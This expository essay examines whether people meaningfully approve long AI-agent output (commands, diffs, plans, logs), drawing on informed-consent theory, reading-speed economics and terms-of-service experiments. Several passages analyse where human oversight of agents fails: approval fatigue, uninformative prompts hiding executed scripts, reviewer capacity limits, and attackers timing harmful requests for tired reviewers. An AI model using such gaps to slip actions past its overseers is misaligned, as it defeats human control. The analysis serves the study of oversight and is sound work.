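# Can people give informed approval to long machine-generated output?

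## What people are asked to approve, and when approval counts as consent

An AI agent is a system, usually running on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Some steps do damage when they go wrong, so many agents stop at certain points until a person approves or refuses the next step. These stops are meant to keep the person in charge. How well they do so depends on what the person knows when answering, and agents produce more text than most people have time to read.

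Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new version of its payment library. The agent works for twenty minutes and then displays a 1,500-line diff, which lists the lines added to and removed from existing files. Below the diff, it asks to run a shell command, which is an instruction to the computer's operating system. The command, `npm test`, starts the project's automated tests. The programmer scrolls for a few seconds and presses "approve".

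The programmer has now accepted 1,500 lines of edits to the payment code and given permission to run `npm test`. That command runs whatever script the project's files define as `test`, and the agent has just edited those files. Although the command looks harmless, approving it therefore also permits running code that nobody has read.

### Kinds of payload

Here, a payload is everything a person sees and must accept or refuse in one decision. Payloads differ in how long they are, how often they come and how easily someone can undo the result.

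The most familiar kind of text people are asked to approve is the disclosure, such as a privacy policy, the terms of an online service, or a consent form before surgery. It is long, and a person usually accepts it once. Online, acceptance tends to take the form of clickwrap, a button or box that records agreement to a text the person need not open. Some of the length has a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a medical form listing every serious risk can grow so long that it hinders comprehension. How much can be undone after acceptance varies. Anyone can close an account, but they can't take back data that a company has already passed on, and a patient can't reverse the removal of an appendix.

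At the other extreme, an approval prompt halts the agent over one specific action, and a person can usually read it in seconds. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, consists of the command `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite" and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; and no. The burden comes from the number of prompts, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts at dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Repetition weakens attention, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people no longer look closely at what they approve.

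A short prompt can also hide a lot of text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and an uninformative prompt was among the causes in 31 of them. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets an arbitrary script run. In another, the coding agent Codex was asked to replace one word in one file. It presented a chained script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, along with an option to stop asking about that kind of edit. Zhong and colleagues conclude that users cannot make informed approvals from such prompts. That is true for commands that launch other code, but too strong for a command that creates a folder, because its text describes nearly everything it does.

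The harm from approving a prompt unread depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome were beyond recovery. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic sampled ordinary traffic, while Zhong and colleagues counted publicly reported incidents and attacks. Very few approvals matter much, but a mistake in one of those few may be permanent.

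Like a disclosure, a diff can run to thousands of lines, and each new piece of work produces another one. Teams usually handle it as a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. The change is fairly easy to reverse because version-control software keeps the earlier text. Claude Code can also rewind edits made with its own editing tools, but Anthropic warns that it can't rewind changes that a shell command made to files. The programmer with the payment library could undo the 1,500 lines with little trouble, but might be unable to undo the effects of the command.

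A plan comes earlier and describes in prose what the agent intends to do. Rejecting it wastes almost no effort because no work has happened yet, but approving it can commit the person to more than the text contains. For example, according to Anthropic, one of the responses Claude Code offers accepts the plan and also switches the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the person's place.

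The log of past steps is the longest thing people are asked to approve, and it comes last. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an overseer would have to follow the model's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and its outputs. This material accumulates faster than people can meaningfully review it. Someone who reads the log afterwards can still discard the result, but it is too late to refuse any of the steps, and discarding the result won't make a leaked password secret again.

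Some approvals cover actions outside the payload. A standing rule is a decision in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions, and a single click can create one. If the programmer answers `npm test` with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same project. Anthropic offers that option only on prompts that can show everything the rule would allow. Even so, the prompt can show only the wording of future commands, because the code that `npm test` will run next month does not exist yet. Recent versions of Claude Code start new sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. As a result, many users answer fewer prompts about single actions, and their oversight depends more on rules, plans and finished diffs.

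### Authorising and checking

Mitchell and colleagues trace the "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm, and to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions. Someone who presses "approve" on an agent's command appears to do both jobs.

Authorising changes who may do what, and who answers for it. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, worked this out for patients and research subjects. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a person who authorises takes on responsibility for an act and hands someone else the authority to carry it out. The scope is up to the authoriser: one can permit a single, carefully described procedure, or permit anything within general guidelines. Depending on the circumstances, the two parties then share responsibility for the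 consequences or the authoriser bears all of it, provided the other party was not negligent. (An agent fits this last clause badly. A program cannot answer for negligence, so whatever share would have been its own must fall on the user or on the company that built it.)

Checking an action is simpler than authorising it. A reviewer looks for a mistake and stops the action if they find one. One can measure checking by its detection rate, the share of harmful items that reviewers notice and refuse. Authorisation has no equivalent measure because it either took place or did not.

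Suppose the payment-library change is submitted as a GitHub pull request to a project that requires approvals from people with permission to write to the code. A volunteer without that permission reads all 1,500 lines and finds that the new code refunds some customers twice. The review has succeeded as a check, but it can't authorise the change, because GitHub says the approvals that count toward merging it into the main code come from people with write or admin permission. The volunteer can't stop the change either. A request for changes is purely informational unless the project has a rule that lets it block merging, and that rule applies only to reviewers with at least write access.

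Now suppose the project's owner merges the change without opening the diff or the volunteer's comment. The owner has not checked the change at all but has still authorised it, because they had the power to admit the code and used it. They will have to answer for the double refunds.

A team can have different people authorise and check the work. Where a project requires approvals, someone who asks Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, for a pull request may approve the result, but GitHub does not count that approval toward the required number, so somebody else has to review it. A programmer working at their own terminal is usually the one who sets the task, wants it finished and permits each step, and is also the only person placed to catch an error. Mitchell and colleagues regard this combination of roles as one reason why oversight of agents works badly. It also explains why "approval" is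 ambiguous in discussions of agents, where it can mean either checking an action or authorising it. Evidence that people miss dangerous commands counts against approval as a check, but leaves open whether they authorised the commands they missed.

### The conditions of informed consent

Writers on medical ethics and law usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp think this list doesn't define informed consent, because it grew out of malpractice law and describes what hospitals must do. A physician who is about to undergo a familiar procedure, for example, can give well-informed consent without any disclosure. But agreement alone is not enough, because a patient who takes the doctor's recommendation as an order has submitted to it without giving permission.

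Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, say that a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in the substantial absence of control by others. They argue that requiring complete understanding would make consent impossible to obtain, but that treating a signature on a form as consent would make it so easy to obtain that the term would lose its moral significance. On their account, patients must understand the material information, which is what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives. By that standard, a programmer approving a 1,500-line change need not know every line, but would need to know that the change alters how refunds work.

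In their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish understanding *that* one is authorising from understanding *what* one is authorising. Programmers who press "approve" nearly always understand that they are authorising something, but they may not understand what it is whenever the material is long or opaque. Faden and Beauchamp also define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a shopkeeper who cannot read code may be competent to authorise a change to the shop's website but unable to check it.

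Faden and Beauchamp also separate autonomous authorisation from effective consent, their term for consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought and detailed discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

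An "approve" button collects only effective consent, because the software proceeds on a click regardless of what the person understands or intends. Faden and Beauchamp suggest comparing consent rules partly by their false positives, the approvals that meet the rule without being substantially autonomous. Most research on people who click through long texts is in effect an attempt to estimate the number of these false positives.

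These ideas fit software imperfectly. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, where it developed, though they grant that it could cover any substantially autonomous authorisation, even of appliance repairs or bank withdrawals. Approving an agent's command is much closer to authorising a repair than to consenting to surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether even a patient must understand what they are consenting to or need only have had a fair chance to. The conditions are still useful for software because they separate things that a single click combines.

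### Five questions for the evidence

Nobody can observe substantial understanding directly. Researchers can observe behaviour that lies near it, and most of what they have measured answers one of five questions:

1. Did the person open the payload?
2. Did the person read it?
3. Did the person understand it?
4. Did the person notice what was wrong with it?
5. Did the person have a workable way to refuse?

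Opening the output is the reader's part in disclosure. Reading and understanding it both relate to the condition of understanding, and noticing is part of checking. The question about refusal corresponds only loosely to voluntariness, because Faden and Beauchamp are concerned with coercion and manipulation by other people, whereas a programmer who wants to say no mostly faces inconvenience. According to Anthropic, a bare "no" to an ordinary prompt in Claude Code stops the agent's turn, while a "no" with a written reason lets it continue. This makes refusal workable, but writing a reason for each of a hundred prompts takes more than trivial effort.

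The answer to one question can be yes even when the answer to the one before it is no. A programmer who dictated a change line by line may understand it without opening the diff, and a glance is enough to notice a command that deletes the home directory. Where doubt arises also depends on what people are approving. An approval prompt is already on the screen, so the doubt is whether the person understands its effects, whereas a privacy policy is behind a link that the person may not have opened.

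Click records can show whether someone opened a text. The time spent on the page limits how much they can have read, but they may have read much less, because the page can stay open while they do something else. Eye-tracking measures reading more directly. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask questions about the content. In a careful test, they also compare the answers with those of people who never saw the text, since readers will get some answers right through prior knowledge or luck.

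The strongest way to test whether people notice a problem is to plant one, such as a harmful clause, defect or command, and see whether they catch it. Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The advantage of this design is that researchers know approving the command is a mistake. However, the trial cannot fully separate failing to notice from failing to care. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so some may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway because nothing of their own was at stake.

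Logs of everyday use avoid that artificiality and cover far more decisions, but they don't show whether each request should have been approved. A high approval rate could come equally from a careful reviewer of harmless requests or from someone who never looks. Telling these apart requires the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which usage logs seldom contain. The logs can also miss human review. Anthropic concedes that an agent that seems to act alone in the company's records may have a human reviewer further along, inside a customer's own system. Collections of accidents, such as the one Zhong and colleagues assembled, are good evidence of how approval fails but poor evidence of how often, because people don't file reports about commands that went well.

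Interviews and surveys can show why people skim, and what they look at when they have two minutes to review a change that needs an hour. They are weaker evidence of whether people did what they describe. Researchers can study refusal by inspecting the interface itself, to see whether it has a "no" button and what happens when someone clicks it. To find out how much the consequences of refusing matter, researchers would have to vary them. For one group, "no" would end the task, and for another it would send the agent to find a safer route. The researchers could then compare how often each group rejects the same planted command.

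## How long reading takes and when it is worth the time

People can read only so fast, so the length of an output and the time someone took to approve it are sometimes enough to show that they didn't read it. Estimating how long the output takes to read also gives a rough idea of when a sensible person would read all of it.

### Reading speeds for prose and code

The psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 17,887 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person's reading speed is slower*). Speeds ranged from just over 100 to nearly 400 words a minute in studies with very short passages, and were closer to the average for longer texts. Brysbaert included only studies in which people read for pleasure or comprehension, and left out those that made them memorise the text. People probably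 read a contract full of unfamiliar terms more slowly.

At 238 words a minute, an 8,000-word policy takes 34 minutes to read. That is long for a single privacy policy. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of language model providers' privacy policies and found an average length of 3,346 words, which takes 14 minutes at the same speed. Reading them may take longer, because a standard readability formula put the 2025 versions at the level of someone near the end of a university degree.

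The usual figures for code are recommended reviewing speeds, which may differ from how fast people actually go. Smart Bear Software, a vendor of code review tools, analysed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines at the technology company Cisco, in a study that ended in May 2006. The account on CMCrossroads, a website for software professionals, recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, covering fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers at Cisco found fewer defects per line when they had more code to review or went faster. However, they chose their own pace, and some may have gone faster because the code was simple and had few defects.

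*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that programmers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. A slow and careful review can therefore still miss a large share. The study used two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record and review their own work. Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for the developers' ability and had no review tool to sell.

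Both studies predate AI agents, but they give a rough idea of how long review takes. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line diff takes 5 to 10 hours, spread over at least four sittings if the reviewer stops after 90 minutes each time. The CMCrossroads article suggests that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour, and so finishes this diff in under two hours, probably isn't looking at the code at all. A diff that mostly renames things or updates generated files will take less time. Reviewing an agent's code may take longer than these rates imply, because the programmers Kemerer and Paulk studied were reviewing code they had written themselves.

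### The yearly cost of reading privacy policies

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would spend reading privacy policies if they read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. The median policy on the 75 most popular sites was 2,514 words long, which takes ten minutes to read at the 250 words a minute they assumed. From browsing data, they estimated that the average person visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take 244 hours a year (the paper's conclusion gives 201, which doesn't match its own table), or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

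McDonald and Cranor then valued an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage. For 221 million internet users, the total came to $781 billion a year. This figure is much less reliable than the number of hours. People visited only about a third of the sites at work, yet those sites account for $617 billion of the total. If everyone had done all the reading at home, the 244 hours would have cost about $240 billion.

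The browsing data are now eighteen years old, so these totals are mostly of historical interest, but the paper's experiment on skimming is still relevant. McDonald and Cranor gave 212 people one of six policies each and asked them questions about it. Finding the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines, typically took 6.3 minutes. Answering all the questions about a policy of roughly 2,500 words took a median of 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice as long as reading it straight through, which suggests that working out what a policy means for oneself takes longer than reading it.

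Later, in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar (2022) estimated how long it would take to read the terms of service and privacy policies of 70 digital services. With both documents combined, 57 services took an hour or more, and 34 of those took at least two hours. The documents of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, ran to 123,049 words. Obar's estimate for them was 10.2 hours, or about 200 words a minute; at Brysbaert's average speed, they would take 8.6 hours. An hour at Obar's pace covers about 12,000 words, so 8,000 words is less than users must accept to sign up for most of these services.

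### When reading pays

Hardly anyone does this reading, and in an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 98% of participants missed clauses that included giving up a first-born child as payment. McDonald and Cranor suggest that people weigh the benefit of reading against the cost, at least implicitly, and skip the text when the cost seems higher. One can make that comparison exact with five quantities:

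- p is the chance that the payload is harmful.
- d is the chance that reading catches the harm, if there is any.
- L is the loss that catching it avoids.
- w is the value of an hour of the reader's time.
- t is the time that reading takes, in hours.

Someone who approves without reading expects to lose p × L on average. Someone who reads first still misses a harmful payload with probability 1 − d, so they expect to lose p × (1 − d) × L, and they also spend w × t on reading. Reading is the cheaper course when

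p × d × L > w × t

This assumes that refusing costs nothing and that the reader never rejects a harmless payload by mistake.

Suppose that one command in a thousand is harmful, that reading catches 80% of the harmful ones, that each harmful command that runs costs $5,000, and that the reader's time is worth $100 an hour. Reading a command then saves $4 on average (0.001 × 0.8 × $5,000), which equals the cost of 2.4 minutes of the reader's time. It is worth spending thirty seconds on a command, which costs 83 cents, but not twenty minutes, which costs $33.

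With the same p, d and w, reading the 8,000-word policy costs $57 and is worthwhile only if a harmful clause could cost more than about $71,000. Reviewing the 2,000-line diff costs $500 to $1,000. If a ten-hour review catches half of the harmful changes and each would cost $5,000, the review pays only when the chance of a harmful change is above 40%.

That last comparison slightly understates the value of code review, because it treats a diff as either harmful or fine. Most diffs have many small faults. According to the CMCrossroads article, a thousand lines of new code can be expected to contain at least 50 defects, and reviewers find around 15 an hour. At $100 an hour, each defect costs about $7 to find, which many teams would pay even if none of the defects were disastrous. (These rates are for code that people wrote in 2006, and an agent that runs its own tests may leave fewer small faults.)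 For a diff, then, the left side of the inequality should add up all the defects a reviewer might catch.

So not reading can be rational. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that people who ignore security advice are making a reasonable choice, because the direct harm from attacks that the advice prevents is generally small compared with the effort of following it. But a rational approval may still be uninformed. The inequality counts only one benefit of reading, which is catching harm. Someone who correctly decides that a text isn't worth 34 minutes still doesn't know what they have agreed to, so they lack the understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require for informed consent.

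A programmer who considers only their own costs will read too little when others bear most of the loss. Suppose the online shop's customers would lose most of the $5,000 and the programmer only $500. Reading is then worth 40 cents to the programmer, who has reason to read for only 14 seconds, although for everyone taken together it is still worth 2.4 minutes. A similar problem affects the length of the payload. A colleague who has an agent write 2,000 lines in a few minutes doesn't have to spend the ten hours it takes to review them, and so has little reason to keep the change short.

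Experience also changes people's estimates of p. Someone who has approved 500 harmless commands will expect the next one to be harmless, which is a fair inference as long as the agent keeps doing the same kind of work. But people learn mostly from the errors they catch. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions that must review large volumes of AI output, Naito (2026) points out that the errors an institution sees depend on its detection rate. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful requests will see eight, while one who catches 20% will see two. Unless the missed requests cause damage that someone traces back to them, the second reviewer has reason to think the agent is four times as safe as it looks to the first. Naito adds that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate number of the errors that remain.

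### What the inequality leaves out

The result of the worked example depends heavily on p, which hardly anyone knows. If one command in a hundred is harmful, the break-even point rises to 24 minutes, and the 20-minute reading becomes worth the time. If one in ten thousand is harmful, the break-even point drops to 14 seconds. People can't easily tell these cases apart from everyday experience, because even when the true figure is one in a thousand, a hundred requests in a row have a 90% chance of all being harmless.

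It isn't always clear what counts as harmful, either. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and judge the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might differ more or less than this, but two colleagues who disagree that much about risk could both apply the inequality correctly and still read very different amounts.

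A fixed chance of harm is a reasonable assumption for accidents, but an attacker can choose when to act. Harmful requests may then arrive when the reviewer is tired or busy. If d is lowest when p is highest, multiplying their averages overstates what the reviewer will catch. An attacker may also learn which requests people have stopped reading, so a reviewer has some reason to read an occasional routine request at random, even if its apparent p is too low to justify the time.

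The inequality also compares only reading everything with reading nothing, but in practice most people skim. A sensible reader continues while the next minute is worth more than it costs. Suppose 30 seconds with the payload from the worked example would give a 40% chance of catching the harm, and another 20 minutes would raise this to 80%. The first 30 seconds bring $2 of benefit for 83 cents. The next 20 minutes bring another $2 for $33, so the reader should stop after the first 30 seconds.

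The value of reading depends on whether the reader knows where to look. The programmer with the 1,500-line payment change could read just the 100 lines that deal with refunds, which takes 15 to 30 minutes at the recommended rates. That time is well spent if the fault is in those lines, but the programmer will miss it if the agent broke something in a file that seemed irrelevant. A shopkeeper who can't read code has a d close to zero however long they look, and would do better to pay someone else to check the change.

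### Attention as a daily budget

The analysis so far has treated each payload separately and valued every hour of reading at $100. In practice, a reviewer can read carefully for only a limited number of hours a day. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, that is enough time to read 1,200 to 4,000 lines, so a single 2,000-line diff could take up all of a week's review time.

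*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. Across the projects, however, human reviewers left fewer comments per line. They may be reading less closely, but cleaner code or automated reviewers that comment first could also explain the drop.

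Naito proposes that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Past that point, either some items go unread or all of them get less attention. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites one piece of evidence from patent examiners. When a promotion cuts the hours they have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

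A fixed reading budget also means that a review that looks worthwhile by itself can be a mistake if it displaces more valuable reading. Say a programmer can manage 90 minutes of careful reading a day. They could spend 30 seconds on each of 180 prompts, or use all of it on 300 to 600 lines of a diff. If reading each prompt is worth $4, as in the worked example, reading all the prompts is worth $720, or $480 an hour. Reading the diff instead must therefore be worth more than $480 an hour, not just more than the programmer's $100 an hour.

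This calculation assumes that the 180th prompt gets as much attention as the first. Turan's paper drops that assumption. In its simulation, a program called a guard gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run, and sends the rest to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action until they have done a set number of reviews, which Turan calls their capacity. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

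In this model, asking for approval more often eventually makes the system less safe. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions lets 42% through. The guard allows some dangerous actions without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches more of the others. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sends 72% of the actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees everything.

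These results come from modelling, not from a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers with rest. Turan also measures capacity in number of reviews, so a one-line command tires the reviewer as much as a 2,000-line diff. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday settings because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. When only one request in a thousand is harmful, nearly all reviews are of harmless requests, so the best share to send for review could be far below 64%.

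Turan suggests measuring the fatigue curve on real reviewers next. A guard could then choose which actions to send for review by weighing the expected benefit of each review against the attention the reviewer has left. It would need estimates of p, d and L for each action, which a risk score alone doesn't provide.

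## Experiments with terms of service, privacy policies and medical consent forms

Reading times suggest that most people can't have read the long texts they accept. Researchers can't tell from reading times alone what people miss or whether a better text would help, so they have invented companies, written terms and policies for them, and recorded what people did before pressing "I agree".

### The NameDrop experiments

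Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch made up a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for it. On the first page, students could join at once, which also meant accepting the privacy policy, or open the policy first. The terms of service came next and could not be bypassed in this way, so every student at least saw them. Judging by the estimated reading times, the policy was about 8,000 words long and the terms a little over 4,000.

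Seventy-four percent of the students joined without opening the policy. Those who did open it spent a median of 14 seconds on it, though a few patient readers raised the mean to a little over a minute. The median time on the terms of service was also 14 seconds, long enough to read about 55 words.

The terms contained two planted clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and data brokers. The other demanded users' first-born child. According to the wording Sovern quotes on a consumer-law blog, that clause stayed enforceable until 2050 against users who had no children yet. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students missed the clauses and 93% accepted the terms. The few who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

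Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel. This time the 7,727-word privacy policy also had two planted clauses, one on data sharing and one letting NameDrop record from a user's camera or microphone without further notice. The 4,741-word terms demanded a kidney instead of a first-born child. Users had to give it to NameDrop within six months and pay for the surgery themselves, and anyone without a kidney to spare would owe a substitute such as a hand or an eyeball.

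The older adults behaved much like the students. Of the 500, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and the 112 who opened it spent a median of 24 seconds there. The median time on the terms was 32 seconds, and 83.4% accepted them. When the researchers then asked about concerns, four people mentioned the organs, one mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA.

Counting the people who listed the kidney clause as a concern may understate how many noticed it, because someone who took it for a joke might not have listed it. Counting refusals probably overstates the number. Of the 83 people who rejected the terms, at most four named the clause, and as a group the 83 spent no longer on the text than the people who accepted it. Most of them probably refused for some other reason, so the detection rate was at most 16.6% and probably closer to 1%.

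People also described their own habits inaccurately. Only 48% of the older adults said they often or sometimes clicked "join" without reading, but 78% had just skipped the policy. They also reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up.

### What participants had at stake

Participants in the NameDrop experiments had reason not to worry about the policies they accepted. According to the sign-up page, the older adults were evaluating the site before its launch and their accounts could be deleted afterwards. The students had even more reason not to worry, because the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop, according to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016). Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concede that trust in a university may have led people to accept the policies without scrutiny. But they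 argue that people rely on trust in real life too, for instance when friends already use a service, and that universities regularly ask students to accept software that threatens their privacy.

This reply is reasonable but doesn't establish how many people would read the terms if they had something to lose. Browsing records from real software sites help a little. They show even fewer people opening the terms, so the laboratory setting evidently didn't cause people to ignore them.

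Another way to test the objection is to pay people for understanding. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) describes six randomised online trials with 7,953 people in the United Kingdom. Participants knew they would be asked questions about what they saw and would earn roughly 10 pence for each right answer. In the second trial, only 16% of the control group pressed the button on a shop's sign-up page that opened its privacy policy. However, this incentive was also weak, because a perfect score on the eight questions would have earned only about 80 pence.

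The stakes of ordinary terms are often low as well. The European Commission's *Study on consumers’ attitudes towards online Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (2016) asked about a thousand people in the Netherlands and Poland whether they had run into trouble in the past year because they didn't know the terms of a purchase. About 27% had, and most of the problems cost less than €100. Even if each person affected had one problem that cost €500, the expected loss would be about €133 a year, which would justify only a few hours of reading. By the inequality in the previous section, most people who skip the terms of an online shop are making a sensible choice. But none of these experiments put at risk anything as valuable as a company's customer database, which a single command could delete.

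### Links and text shown by default

Most NameDrop users never saw the privacy policy because they had to choose to open it. Steinfeld's 2016 eye-tracking study, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch summarise, tested how much that matters. One group of 64 people had a checkbox for agreeing to a privacy statement and a link to it, and almost 80% ticked the box without following the link. Another group had the 451-word statement in front of them and looked at it for close to a minute. Reading it all at an average speed takes nearly two minutes, so even in this group many people probably read only part of it.

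The much larger European Commission study had 1,000 participants in each of 12 countries place orders in mock online shops. When the terms were behind a link, 9.4% opened them. When people had to scroll through the terms to continue, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them. The real difference is probably smaller, because the second figure is self-reported and the two figures come from separate experiments.

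In the first of the Behavioural Insights Team trials, 1,812 people saw the checkout page for a T-shirt and then answered eight multiple-choice questions about the terms of sale. People who had only a link to the terms answered 3.4 correctly on average. Those who saw the same terms in a scrollable box on the page answered about 4.3 correctly, an improvement of 26%. They still got almost half the questions wrong, even though they earned money for right answers.

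Displaying a text probably helps most when the text is short. Steinfeld's participants spent close to a minute on a 451-word text. The older adults in the NameDrop experiment spent an average of 81 seconds on a text ten times as long. The participants and settings differed, but the comparison suggests that people will spend only a minute or so on a text, whatever its length.

This is partly encouraging for an agent's approval prompt. The programmer will almost certainly read the words `npm test`, but the script they run is hidden, like text behind a link. Showing a ten-line script in the prompt would probably get many more people to look at it. Showing all 1,500 lines of the payment-library change would ensure that everyone opened it, but would do little to make people read it.

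An easier way to get people to open a text is to tell them how long it takes to read. In the European Commission study, a note that the terms took less than five minutes to read raised the share who opened them from 9.4% to 19.8%. The Behavioural Insights Team tried a similar label on the shop's privacy policy, and the share rose from about 16% to 33%. Two separate experiments found this effect, which makes it one of the more dependable findings in this field. It may not hold for long texts. The Behavioural Insights Team leaves open whether a label such as "3 hour read" would put people off, and an accurate label for a 2,000-line diff would be "5 to 10 hours".

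The time label doubled the number of people who opened the policy but raised the number of right answers by only 14%. A different message, which addressed people by name and told them they controlled who got their data, raised scores by 22% but had little effect on how many people opened the policy. The Behavioural Insights Team could not explain this. Scores differed between the groups even among people who had never opened the policy, although nothing in the messages could have helped them answer. The differences may be due to chance, or the messages may have attracted different kinds of people to the policy.

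### Shorter and simpler text

Lawmakers and consumer groups often recommend writing disclosures more clearly. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested this advice in a survey about risky sexual behaviour, where people have good reason to care who sees their answers. The details here come from the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. The researchers stated in a privacy notice that they would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it locked up. Respondents saw one of six versions of the notice, which described the same policy but differed in how closely they followed the usual advice to use clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation and an easy-to-read font. A control group saw a blank screen.

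Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on how well people understood it, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. People who saw the clearest version were satisfied with the policy, as was the control group, which saw no policy.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, so readers might suspect that his views shaped the results. To guard against this, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. Doing so doesn't rule out a poor design, but it makes it harder to adjust the analysis to fit the conclusion.

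In one experiment in the European Commission study, people had to scroll through terms that differed in length and complexity but not in substance. Of those who got an extremely short and simple version, 26.5% said they had read all of it, compared with 10.5% of those who got the standard long version. Those who got the short version also did better on a test of the content, though some of the effects were small.

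The Behavioural Insights Team tried many more changes, with mixed results. The table shows how some of them affected the number of right answers, compared with the control version in the same trial. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Text | Change | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop's terms, behind a link | Full terms in a box on the page | 26% more |
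| | Four key terms with icons on the page | 34% more |
| | Four key terms as questions and answers | 36% more |
| Insurance comparison site's privacy policy | Explanations that appear as people fill in each field | 9% more |
| | Key points hidden under headings that people click | No clear change |
| Social network's privacy policy, 1,900 words | Icons throughout | 8% fewer |
| Mobile phone contract, 1,440 words | Cut to 700 words | No clear change |
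| Room-sharing site's terms, 1,000 words | Shorter words and sentences | No clear change |

Cutting the phone contract in half made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the European Commission study. This may be because people who are paid for right answers are willing to read 1,440 words, whereas ordinary shoppers give up sooner and so gain more from a shorter text. If so, shortening a text helps mainly by getting more people to read it, and clearer wording does little for people who have already decided not to. This would also fit Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result, since the advice they tested was mostly about style and layout.

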